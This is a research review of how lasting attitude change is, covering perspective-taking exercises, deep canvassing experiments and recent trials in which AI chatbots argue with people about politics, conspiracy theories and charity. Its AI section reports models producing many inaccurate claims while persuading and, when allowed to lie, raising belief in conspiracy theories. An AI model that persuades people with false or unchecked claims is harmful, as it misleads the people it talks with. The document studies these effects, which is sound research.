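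Sustained practice may be more effective than a single session. *Building Inter-Ethnic Cohesion in Schools* describes a randomised trial of a perspective-taking programme in Turkish elementary schools that had taken in many Syrian refugee children. The programme significantly reduced violence between pupils. A reduction in violence is a more impressive outcome than a signature, but the children could also practise what they learned with their classmates.

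### Automatic preferences that returned within days

The largest comparison of brief exercises meant to reduce prejudice measured implicit racial preferences, which researchers infer from how quickly people respond rather than from what they say. In the Implicit Association Test, participants sort faces and words with two keys. In one round, they press one key for white faces and good words, and the other for Black faces and bad words. In another round, the pairings are reversed. People who sort faster when white faces share a key with good words count as having an implicit preference for white people.

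In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) tested 17 brief treatments, submitted by research teams in a contest, on 17,021 people. Eight worked immediately, including treatments that showed people admired Black figures and notorious white ones, repeatedly paired Black faces with good things, or taught strategies for overriding bias. Treatments that engaged people with others' perspectives were among the least effective, along with those that asked people to consider egalitarian values or put them in a positive mood.

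In the most effective treatment, participants read a story in which a white man violently attacks them and a young Black man rescues them. They then learned that the next task was supposed to confirm that white is bad and Black is good. The story reduced implicit preferences by 0.49 standard deviations. It used imagination, but not to show what life is like for a Black person.

In a follow-up study with 6,321 participants, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) retested the eight successful treatments and a sham treatment that had also lowered scores. All nine lowered scores again immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. The study left out the perspective-taking treatments because they had shown no immediate effect.

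These results are limited evidence about values, because the test measures how easily people pair faces with words, not which goals they put first. A woman who has spent her career fighting discrimination might still pair white faces with good words faster, because she has seen the same films and news reports as everyone else. Lai and colleagues point out that scores can also change when the underlying associations do not, for instance if people adopt a new strategy for the task. None of the nine treatments changed the racial preferences that people openly reported.

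The sequel is therefore strong evidence that a short exercise is unlikely to change automatic responses for long, but only indirect evidence about values. It also doesn't rule out lasting change from other treatments. Of 585 earlier studies on changing implicit associations, only 22 measured effects beyond a single session. Nine found lasting change, seven did not, and six had mixed results.

### Whether imagining makes people more accurate

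Someone who imagines a stranger's life may come to care more about him and still misunderstand him. Simonovits and colleagues expected their game to make players better at reading emotions, so they asked everyone to guess what people in ten photographs were feeling. Players guessed 66.9% correctly and the control group 64.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The players may have been tired after so much reading, and recognising a facial expression is only a small part of understanding someone's life.

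Drawing on one's own experience can even mislead. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) report in *Different faces of empathy* that feeling similar to another person disrupts recognition of that person's negative emotions. For example, a man who was relieved to lose a job he hated might miss a colleague's shame at losing hers. This is a particular risk for exercises that ask people how they themselves would feel, as the story about homelessness did.

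Simulations can also mislead people. Herrera and colleagues cite an experiment in which covering people's eyes to imitate blindness increased their concern for blind people but also spread misinformation and reinforced stereotypes. Spending a few minutes in the dark is more like the shock of going blind than like living with blindness for years. In another experiment, people who listened to intrusive sounds meant to imitate schizophrenia had worse attitudes afterwards towards people who have it.

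An obvious remedy is perspective-getting, in which people hear about another person's experience instead of imagining it. Adida, Lo and colleagues (2025) tested perspective-getting about refugees, together with information that corrected misperceptions about them. According to the subtitle of their paper, *When hearts meet minds*, the two had complementary effects. A true story can correct a listener's guesses about one refugee's life, but it can't show how typical that life is. Statistics can help the listener judge that.

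## Doorstep conversations about prejudice

In deep canvassing, a trained canvasser knocks on a stranger's door, asks for their opinion without judging it and exchanges personal stories with them for about ten minutes. Campaigners developed the method to win votes. Political scientists have since tested it in large field experiments that followed participants for several months, which is rare for such a short treatment.

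### A fabricated study and a real one

In 2008, Californians voted to ban same-sex marriage. Staff at the Los Angeles LGBT Center, who had campaigned against the ban, wanted to know why the other side's message had worked. According to the Leading Change Network, an organisation for community organisers, the Center's staff canvassed 100,000 people, looking for opponents of same-sex marriage and learning by trial and error what changed their minds.

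In 2014, Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and the political scientist Donald Green published an apparently rigorous test of these conversations in *Science*. They reported lasting increases in support for same-sex marriage, and campaigners in other countries used the paper as a template. David Broockman, another graduate student, wondered how LaCour had paid for the study. He asked polling firms for quotes, and most told him they could not run such a study.

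*Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) showed that the answers in LaCour's first survey were statistically indistinguishable from those in an existing national survey. The later changes in the answers looked like perfectly regular random noise. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reported that LaCour admitted inventing $793,000 in research grants, and that he appeared to have forged an email and made up a representative of a survey firm. Green asked *Science* to retract the 2014 paper, and it did.

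The fraud left open whether the conversations worked. Within weeks, Broockman and Joshua Kalla were running a real test in Miami with the same Los Angeles organisation.

### What happens at the door

Miami-Dade County had banned discrimination against transgender people in December 2014, and campaigners feared a backlash. The Miami conversations went roughly like this:

1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks for a particular voter and introduces herself as a volunteer for SAVE, a local LGBT organisation.
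2. She tells the voter that he may have to vote on whether to repeal the new law, then asks what he thinks and why.
3. She shows him a video with arguments from both sides and explains what "transgender" means. If she is transgender, she tells him.
4. She asks him about a time when other people judged him negatively for being different.
5. She encourages him to see his own experience as a window into what transgender people go through.
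6. She asks whether the conversation has changed his mind, and how.

In the fifth step, called analogic perspective-taking, the voter understands someone else's situation by comparing it with one of his own. A man whose classmates mocked his stammer, for example, might recall how it felt to dread speaking and see why a transgender woman dreads using a public toilet.

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) explains why this might succeed where argument fails. Changing one's mind means admitting a mistake, and people who feel judged tend to defend themselves, so canvassers don't criticise hostile remarks. A story is also harder to rebut than an argument. If a canvasser points out that immigrants are a small share of the population, a voter can reply that they will still compete for jobs. Canvassers hope that voters will draw the conclusion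 themselves and say it aloud, which is the same self-persuasion that the 30-minute benevolence exercise relied on.

### The Miami results

In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) randomly assigned 1,825 registered voters to this conversation or to a placebo conversation about recycling. The 56 canvassers, 15 of them transgender, reached 501 of these voters at their doors. Broockman and Kalla surveyed those voters online three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. The last survey had 385 respondents, or 77% of the 501.

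The conversation raised voters' warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. On a broader index of acceptance, the average effect across the surveys was 0.16 standard deviations for everyone who came to the door and an estimated 0.22 for those who took part in the conversation.

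Treated voters were significantly more accepting than the placebo group in all four surveys. The conversation worked for both Democrats and Republicans, whether or not the canvasser was transgender. Nobody measured acceptance on the day of the conversation, so we can't calculate what share of the immediate effect lasted. But the difference was still present in the later Miami surveys, whereas the treatments for implicit racial preferences had lost their effect within days.

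The results for the anti-discrimination law are less convincing. After three days and three weeks, treated voters supported it no more than the placebo group did. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group didn't know the word "transgender", so they defined it in the question from the six-week survey onwards. Treated voters were then 0.36 points more supportive than the placebo group on a scale from −3 to +3. The explanation is plausible, and the researchers registered it before that survey, but they changed the question after seeing two null results.

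They then showed everyone one of three real attack advertisements that used stereotypes of transgender people. Support for the law fell in both groups, but treated voters remained 0.40 points more supportive. By three months, the advertisement's effect had worn off and the gap was 0.30 points. Both gaps are statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which can detect a change only in the expected direction. The three-month gap has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the lasting effect on support for the law could be close to zero.

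### Why the researchers survey people first

Broockman and Kalla recruited people before the canvassing, because recruiting them afterwards would probably have drawn mostly those who had enjoyed the conversation. They mailed 68,378 voters invitations to what looked like an unrelated series of opinion surveys, and canvassers visited only those who had answered the first survey.

This made it possible to contact people by email for months. It also reduced demand effects, because each survey contained dozens of questions on other subjects and participants showed no sign of connecting it with the visit. Finally, it made the estimates more precise, because the analysis could adjust for each person's answers from before the visit. In a simple comparison of 500 people in two equal groups, the margin of error is about 0.18 standard deviations, which is larger than the Miami effect. The adjustment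 roughly halved that margin.

The disadvantage is a narrow sample, since fewer than 3% of the Miami voters who received an invitation took the first survey. In a later experiment on immigration, Kalla and Broockman invited 217,600 voters. Of these, 7,870 took the first survey, canvassers reached 2,374 at their doors, and 1,384 answered the final survey.

The people who remained were slightly older, whiter and more politically active than the voters the researchers had invited. When Kalla and Broockman weighted the answers to correct for this, the estimated effects usually grew a little. But weighting can only correct for characteristics the researchers know about, and voter records don't show who enjoys discussing their opinions. People who ignore surveys may be less willing to talk to a stranger at the door, or less open to what they hear. The method also leaves out anyone who isn't registered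 to vote.

### Which parts of the conversation matter

The Miami conversation combined information, arguments, a video, personal stories and sympathetic listening, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered. Kalla and Broockman's three later experiments were preregistered and involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The table gives the average effect across the follow-up surveys, in standard deviations, on their overall index of prejudice and policy views.

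| Topic and setting | What the conversation included | Everyone reached | People who took part | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | Personal stories, video and arguments | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
| Unauthorised immigrants, at the door | Personal stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 | About 4.5 months |
| Unauthorised immigrants, at the door | Arguments only | 0.02 | 0.03 | About 4.5 months |
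| Transgender people, at the door | Personal stories, video story and arguments | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, at the door | Video story and arguments | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by phone | Personal stories and arguments | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

The effects are at most half as large as in Miami. Kalla and Broockman had predicted a weaker result for the experiments about transgender people, because the organisations had never run such conversations, while the Miami team was very experienced. The Miami estimate may also have been somewhat too high by chance. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations matches the average that Lowe found for intergroup contact.

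The immigration experiment took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. Canvassers talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion when they needed it. The effect on policy views was 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after four and a half months. The effect on prejudice was 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05 at the same points. About 70% of each one-week effect remained at the end, though the final effect on prejudice was not quite statistically significant.

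Some of this change came from people who already agreed with the canvassers. The average share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant.

The conversations had no detectable effect when canvassers left out the stories but still made arguments and corrected common misconceptions. This is good evidence against demand effects, since a canvasser who argues for immigrants' rights makes her preferred answer just as obvious without stories. But the stories may not be the only reason for the difference, because conversations with stories lasted 11 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those without.

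In one version of the doorstep experiment on transgender people, canvassers showed voters a video instead of telling their own stories or asking voters for theirs. In the video, a transgender woman describes a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet, until other customers intervened. This version worked about as well as the one with personal stories, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference. Here too, the effects were about the same after voters watched an opposing advertisement.

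*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) then distinguished three ways of using stories. In analogic perspective-taking, voters recall a similar experience of their own. In vicarious perspective-giving, they describe the experience of someone they know from the group. In perspective-getting, they hear about a group member's experience from someone else. Across three field studies, leaving out the prompts for the first two did not weaken the effect, so hearing another person's story was enough to produce it.

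Listening also seems to matter less than campaigners believed. *Listen for a change?* describes a preregistered experiment in which professional canvassers talked to 1,485 Americans by video for about ten minutes. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether they listened attentively and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the conversation more carefully, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

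These findings undermine the original explanation of the Miami results by showing that canvassers don't have to ask voters to take another person's perspective. Broockman and Kalla had suggested that the conversation worked because it encouraged active perspective-taking, though they warned that their experiment couldn't show whether this was responsible. Voters may still imagine the other person's life when they hear a story, since the researchers couldn't control what voters thought. That would fit McAuliffe and colleagues' finding that people who hear about someone's suffering feel almost as much concern when they aren't told to imagine it as when they are.

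Listening could also keep voters in the conversation, an effect the video experiment was not designed to detect. Participants in a video study have already agreed to talk, whereas a voter on his doorstep can leave at any time. About 30% of the voters whom canvassers reached for the full immigration conversation did not finish it, and more might have left if the canvasser had seemed uninterested in them.

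### A test by another team

Most of this evidence comes from Broockman, Kalla and their collaborators. In six of their doorstep experiments, the effect at the first follow-up ranged from about 0.06 standard deviations, for conversations about abortion in Maine, to about 0.2 in Miami. Kalla and Broockman mention an earlier experiment on abortion, which found no effect, as an example of stories failing to persuade.

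*Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, 2025) reports a more independent test, a preregistered experiment with a placebo group. The conversations were about reducing the number of people in jail in Los Angeles County. A community organisation held more than 1,400 of them with voters in mostly white neighbourhoods, according to Brock-Petroshius's dissertation, *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*. One version of the conversation explicitly discussed racism against Black people in the criminal legal system, and the other did not mention race.

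A week later, both versions had increased support for reducing the jail population and for related policies. The effects were less durable than those in the immigration experiment. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens describe them as limited both after voters had seen a counter-message and six months after the conversation.

An earlier conference report by Brock-Petroshius (2024) gives a different account of the same experiment. There, only the version without race increased support for reducing the jail population after one week. Two months later, after voters had seen a counter-message from the Sheriff's Department, only the version about racism did. But her dissertation describes the two versions as similarly effective. Since which version seems more effective depends on the analysis, the differences between them are probably too small or too noisy to guide a campaign. We need a new experiment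 to test whether talking about racism protects voters against counter-messages.

The effects may have faded because voters already had firm opinions about crime, while many people in Miami in 2015 had hardly thought about transgender people. On the settled dispositions model, a brief treatment should last longer when people have no settled view to return to. But Americans also had firm opinions about immigration in 2018, and the effects of doorstep conversations about it lasted more than four months. The difference could instead come from the stories the canvassers used, the counter-message, or chance.

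### How far the change spreads

People's Action Institute (2020), the research and training arm of an American campaign group, reported on a deep-canvassing experiment about immigration in three states, including Michigan. According to People's Action, every 100 conversations produced 8 new supporters of including undocumented immigrants in programmes such as Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Support for including them in other programmes also rose, and approval of Donald Trump fell by 2 percentage points, although the canvassers had mentioned neither those programmes nor Trump. The effects lasted at least five months.

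This is some generalisation, but most of it stays within the subject of immigration. A change in universalism should also make people care more about prisoners or foreigners abroad, which these experiments did not test. Kalla and Broockman also did not measure behaviour, though they list voting and acts of prejudice among the outcomes future studies should examine.

The immigration script was meant to make voters think of compassion, an idea for which Kalla and Broockman cite Rokeach's work on values. A voter who recalls a neighbour's kindness may apply a value he already holds to people he had left out. That could be a moral improvement, but it doesn't require him to rank compassion higher than before. A campaign against immigration could also send canvassers with moving stories about victims of crime. Kalla and Broockman suggest that such competing efforts might cancel out on policy while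 making each side more tolerant of the other.

### What it costs to change a mind

A canvasser whose conversations last 11 minutes can complete about five an hour if someone answers every door immediately. But in the immigration experiment, canvassers reached only 30% of the voters assigned to them. If a canvasser spends two-thirds of her shift walking and knocking on doors that nobody answers, she will complete fewer than two conversations an hour.

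Preparation takes time too. The Los Angeles team trained volunteers for two and a half hours before two hours of conversations. The organisations in the immigration experiment spent about two months preparing, including six weeks testing different questions on voters outside the study.

As a rough estimate, each conversation costs $7.50 in wages if canvassers earn $15 an hour and have two conversations an hour. If 8 in 100 conversations produce a new supporter, as People's Action found for its main policy, each new supporter costs about $94. The cost is higher using the results of the 2018 immigration experiment, where support for a typical policy rose by 2.2 percentage points. At that rate, canvassers would need to reach 45 people at the door to gain one supporter. About 32 of them would complete the conversation, at a cost of roughly $240.

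Neither figure includes training, supervision or travel, and volunteers would lower the wage bill. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon estimate that an ordinary canvassing visit costs about $3, so $7.50 is reasonable for a much longer one. Research costs far more. The Russell Sage Foundation's grant record, *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, lists an award of $142,531 for the Los Angeles jail experiment, or about $100 per conversation, although a research grant also has to cover surveys and analysis.

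For a campaign trying to win a close vote, $94 or even $240 per supporter could be good value, especially as many other ways of persuading voters have no detectable effect. People's Action estimated that its deep canvassing in the 2020 presidential election was 102 times more effective per person than the average presidential persuasion programme. The average programme achieves almost nothing, so even a small effect can be many times larger.

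Changing a whole society this way would be much harder. At 8 new supporters per 100 conversations, gaining a million supporters would take 12.5 million conversations, or about a year's work for 3,000 full-time canvassers. Interest in the method is growing, and representatives of more than 200 organisations have attended the introductory course described in People's Action Institute's *Deep Canvass Institute 2021-2023 Impact Report*. But the 2018 results suggest that a campaign that expands quickly with inexperienced teams would probably have smaller effects than the one in Miami.

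Phone calls avoid walking door to door, but the phone experiment had only half the effect per person reached. Two more recent studies replace the canvasser with software to reduce the cost further: *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*.

### Whether canvassers change too

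Canvassers have many more of these conversations than each voter does, and they receive training and join a team. If repetition and being part of a team help a change last, canvassers should change more than voters. In *Deep Canvass Deep Change* (2019), a report by practitioners, canvassers said they had become much more confident and willing to talk about immigration, including with people in their daily lives. Most of the Miami canvassers also kept volunteering after the experiment ended.

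In surveys, 150 canvassers in three American campaigns reported feeling warmer towards Republican voters after a few weeks of conversations, by about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They warmed to Trump supporters by slightly more than 4 points. Nearly all the canvassers were liberals or moderates, so these were their political opponents. One canvasser was surprised to find that most Trump supporters wanted the same things as she did.

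These surveys had no control group, so other events could have changed the canvassers' feelings. In the largest campaign, only 65% of the canvassers answered the second survey, in the last week before the 2020 election, and those who had enjoyed the work may have been more likely to reply. A campaign with more applicants than places could test whether canvassing itself changes canvassers' feelings by choosing them at random and also surveying the applicants it turned away.

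## Conversations with AI about politics and conspiracy theories

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold thousands of conversations at once, while a canvasser who has to find people at home can finish perhaps two long ones an hour. Researchers have recently had such models argue with people about conspiracy theories, policies and election candidates. Several of these trials are much larger than the canvassing trials, and one team surveyed participants again after a median of ten months.

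### What happens in a typical trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue by text with a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

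Talking to a model changed opinions more than reading its arguments did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10. The gap was slightly larger for GPT-4.5. But a conversation usually contains more than 200 words, so the extra 3 points may come from the additional text rather than the back-and-forth.

Researchers surveyed people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. The conversations had kept 36% of their immediate effect on people's views in one set, which covered ten issues, and 42% in another, which covered a much wider range.

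Hause Lin and colleagues applied a similar design to elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates, and on average their preferences moved towards that candidate. Two later trials on conspiracy theories used the team's method for estimating how much of an immediate change persists.

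### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether people keep believing conspiracy theories because they have never heard good answers to their own reasons. This is a simpler explanation than the one psychologists have often assumed, that evidence does little to change believers' minds because the beliefs meet a need for certainty, control or belonging.

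American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. In the treatment group, the model then spent about eight minutes rebutting each participant's evidence. The control group talked with it about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs.

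Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of treated participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

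The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. Average belief in 15 common conspiracy theories fell by 3 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.5 points below where it had started.

In 2026, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* in *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers that the analysis had not consistently followed the paper's rules for excluding participants and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released a corrected dataset that September. It has slightly fewer participants, and its summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The figures above come from the original analysis, so they may change a little. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags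 paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

Later trials confirm the immediate effect but suggest it may weaken over time. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with a conversation about working from home. About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered again.

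The treatment group's average belief had been 82.3 before the conversation and 67.4 just after it. At the follow-up it was 70.3, so 80% of the fall seemed to remain. But belief had also drifted down in the control group by then, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers put the share of the effect that persisted at 49%, using the method from Lin's team. It predicts each person's change at follow-up from her immediate change:

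change by follow-up = α + β × immediate change + γ × starting belief

β would be 1 if people kept all of their immediate change and 0 if they all returned to their starting belief. In this trial it was 0.49, with a margin of error of 0.04.

This method is more precise because it uses differences between individuals, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment. It counts any immediate change, whatever caused it, and people who change easily on the day may differ in other ways from people who don't. The 49% is therefore not strictly the share of the effect that lasted. However, a direct comparison of the groups found that the effect on belief was still significant after five weeks.

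Models have less evidence to offer when a theory is only a few days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a model lowered belief by about 7 points each time, roughly half the effect on older theories.

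The evidence for lasting effects was mixed. Two months after the first experiment, another gunman was allegedly involved in a plot to kill Trump. Among participants who had earlier had a debunking conversation, the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this plot were about half those among the other participants. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found no significant effect on beliefs about it. Treated participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but this difference was only just significant, and there was some sign that the treatment had affected who returned for the follow-up.

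### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI model or a human, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy issues for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

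The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to world champion debaters, and most could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | No preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
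| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | Top performers among 1,154 people in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 | 4.1 |

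The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately and found none who was reliably more persuasive than AI, so a few weak persuaders don't explain AI's lead. Among people who had opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the participants back. About 69% of those from the first three experiments (2,782 people) rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who returned, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

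The researchers calculated that conversations with AI retained 14% of their effect and conversations with humans retained 5%. The remaining AI effect has a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share retained could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up. But people who had talked with AI and people who had talked with humans were equally likely to return, and AI still had the larger effect after adjustments for drop-out.

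The remaining effect of 1.9 points is a shift in average agreement on a 100-point scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. It could consist of a few large changes or many tiny ones. It is also the effect on paid participants who had agreed to a conversation. Few people may choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy, and persuasion may work differently in ordinary chatbot use.

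### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did with their money. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked with the model Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The control group talked about a neutral topic.

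Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. The model had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked well in earlier research on political action.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. People who had talked with AI gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked with canvassers (margin of error about 3.6 pence), so AI may have kept a small advantage, but not one as large as the original 15 pence.

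If the conversation had made people care more about distant children, they would probably have given more the second time too. But some may have become more generous and felt they had already done their share. A simpler explanation is that the conversation gave them a good reason to donate that day, and by the second decision they had forgotten it or no longer found it compelling.

### Why the number of claims matters more than their accuracy

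In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight sets of instructions. Models instructed to provide facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that imitated deep canvassing or appealed to people's moral values moved opinion less than models with the plain instruction. Tailoring the arguments to information about the participant added less than half a point.

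The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, such as how many nurses had left their jobs. Persuasion was about 0.3 points higher for each additional claim. This correlation alone doesn't show that the claims caused the increase, because an instruction that produces more claims may also change the tone or length of the replies.

The 2026 experiments came closer to testing the cause. The elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Because the limits also made the replies shorter and slower, the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But participants' ratings of how strong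 the arguments were and how much they had learned changed the most, about twice as much as their ratings of how well understood they felt.

Removing the evidence while leaving the rest of the conversation in place is a more direct test. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did this in two experiments on conspiracy beliefs with 2,193 Americans. They varied one feature of the conversation at a time:

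- In some versions, they told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, or presented the conversation as a debate.
- In others, the model gave much shorter replies, tried to inform rather than persuade, or sent a single tailored message instead of having a conversation.
- In one version, the model had to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning.

Only the last change substantially weakened the effect.

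The success of the single message suggests that a model doesn't need a long exchange if it already has a person's reasons for a belief. Generic facts seem less useful. In the experiments after the attacks on Trump and Kirk, a conversation lowered belief by about 6 points more than a fixed list of facts about the event did. The list could not be tailored to whatever detail had made a particular reader suspicious.

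Accuracy made little difference to how persuasive a claim was, apparently because people could not tell true claims from false ones during the conversation. In the 2026 policy experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants who heard more claims felt that they had learned more, whether the extra claims were true or false.

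In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making many claims. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The combinations of model and instructions that they estimated to be most persuasive produced about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

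The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase.

Truth gives an argument an advantage only if the person running the model requires accuracy. When the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This fits the importance of the number of claims, because a model limited to accurate claims soon runs out of them when it argues for a false theory.

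### Facts and stories

These results seem to conflict with the doorstep experiments, in which stories changed people's views but arguments alone had no detectable effect. In the 2026 policy experiments, human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

One reason may be that a canvasser talking for five minutes can make only a few claims, while AI can make dozens. Timing may also matter, because the AI trials measured opinions immediately, while the first survey after the doorstep conversations about immigration came a week later. If people forget facts sooner than stories, arguments would look strong right after a conversation and weak a week later.

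*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, describes conversations between participants and a GPT-3.5 chatbot about free trade and a legal market in kidneys. The chatbot used one of four approaches: arguments about consequences, arguments about moral duties, emotional appeals or stories. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes were still there after a week. After seven weeks, only the stories still had a significant effect. After eighteen weeks, the combined results still showed some change.

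This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer, because one of four similar effects could stay significant by chance while the others fade. The eighteen-week result is more interesting, because very few studies of AI persuasion have measured attitudes that late. In the thesis, people with vivid memories of the conversation had also changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference, so the facts that first persuade people may not be what keeps them persuaded.

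### Whether participants were being polite

Some of the immediate change could be a demand effect, because participants can usually tell which way a model is meant to move them. Rabb and colleagues tested this by telling a third group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without giving any counterarguments. This made the preferred answer obvious, but it lowered belief by only about 4 points compared with the control group, while the full conversation lowered it by 13. A demand effect could explain some of the immediate change, but probably not most of it. *Just the Facts* supports this, since telling people the AI's aim in advance did not substantially change the result.

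Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to attribute to demand effects. A participant has little reason to keep pleasing researchers ten months later, and may not remember which view the AI argued for. But this argument applies only to the 1.9 points that remained. The 11 points that disappeared could have been polite answers, real changes of mind that faded, or a mixture.

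The comparison with human persuaders is more informative about the immediate effect. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or a machine, and both were plainly trying to persuade them, so politeness should have affected both groups about equally. AI's lead of 4 to 8 points therefore probably reflects a real difference in persuasiveness, although most of that lead also disappeared.

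### Whether new information changes values

New information can change someone's attitude to a policy without changing her values. If these conversations persuade people mainly through claims about the world, many of the changes they produce are probably of this kind.

The trial on antisemitic conspiracy theories shows that changing a belief can have little effect on a broader attitude. Although belief in the theories fell by 13 points, participants' overall view of Jews improved by only 1 point more than the control group's, a difference that was not significant. Among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, the difference was 7 points, which suggests that false beliefs were sustaining some of their prejudice. Five weeks later, however, the difference in this smaller group was no longer significant in a direct comparison.

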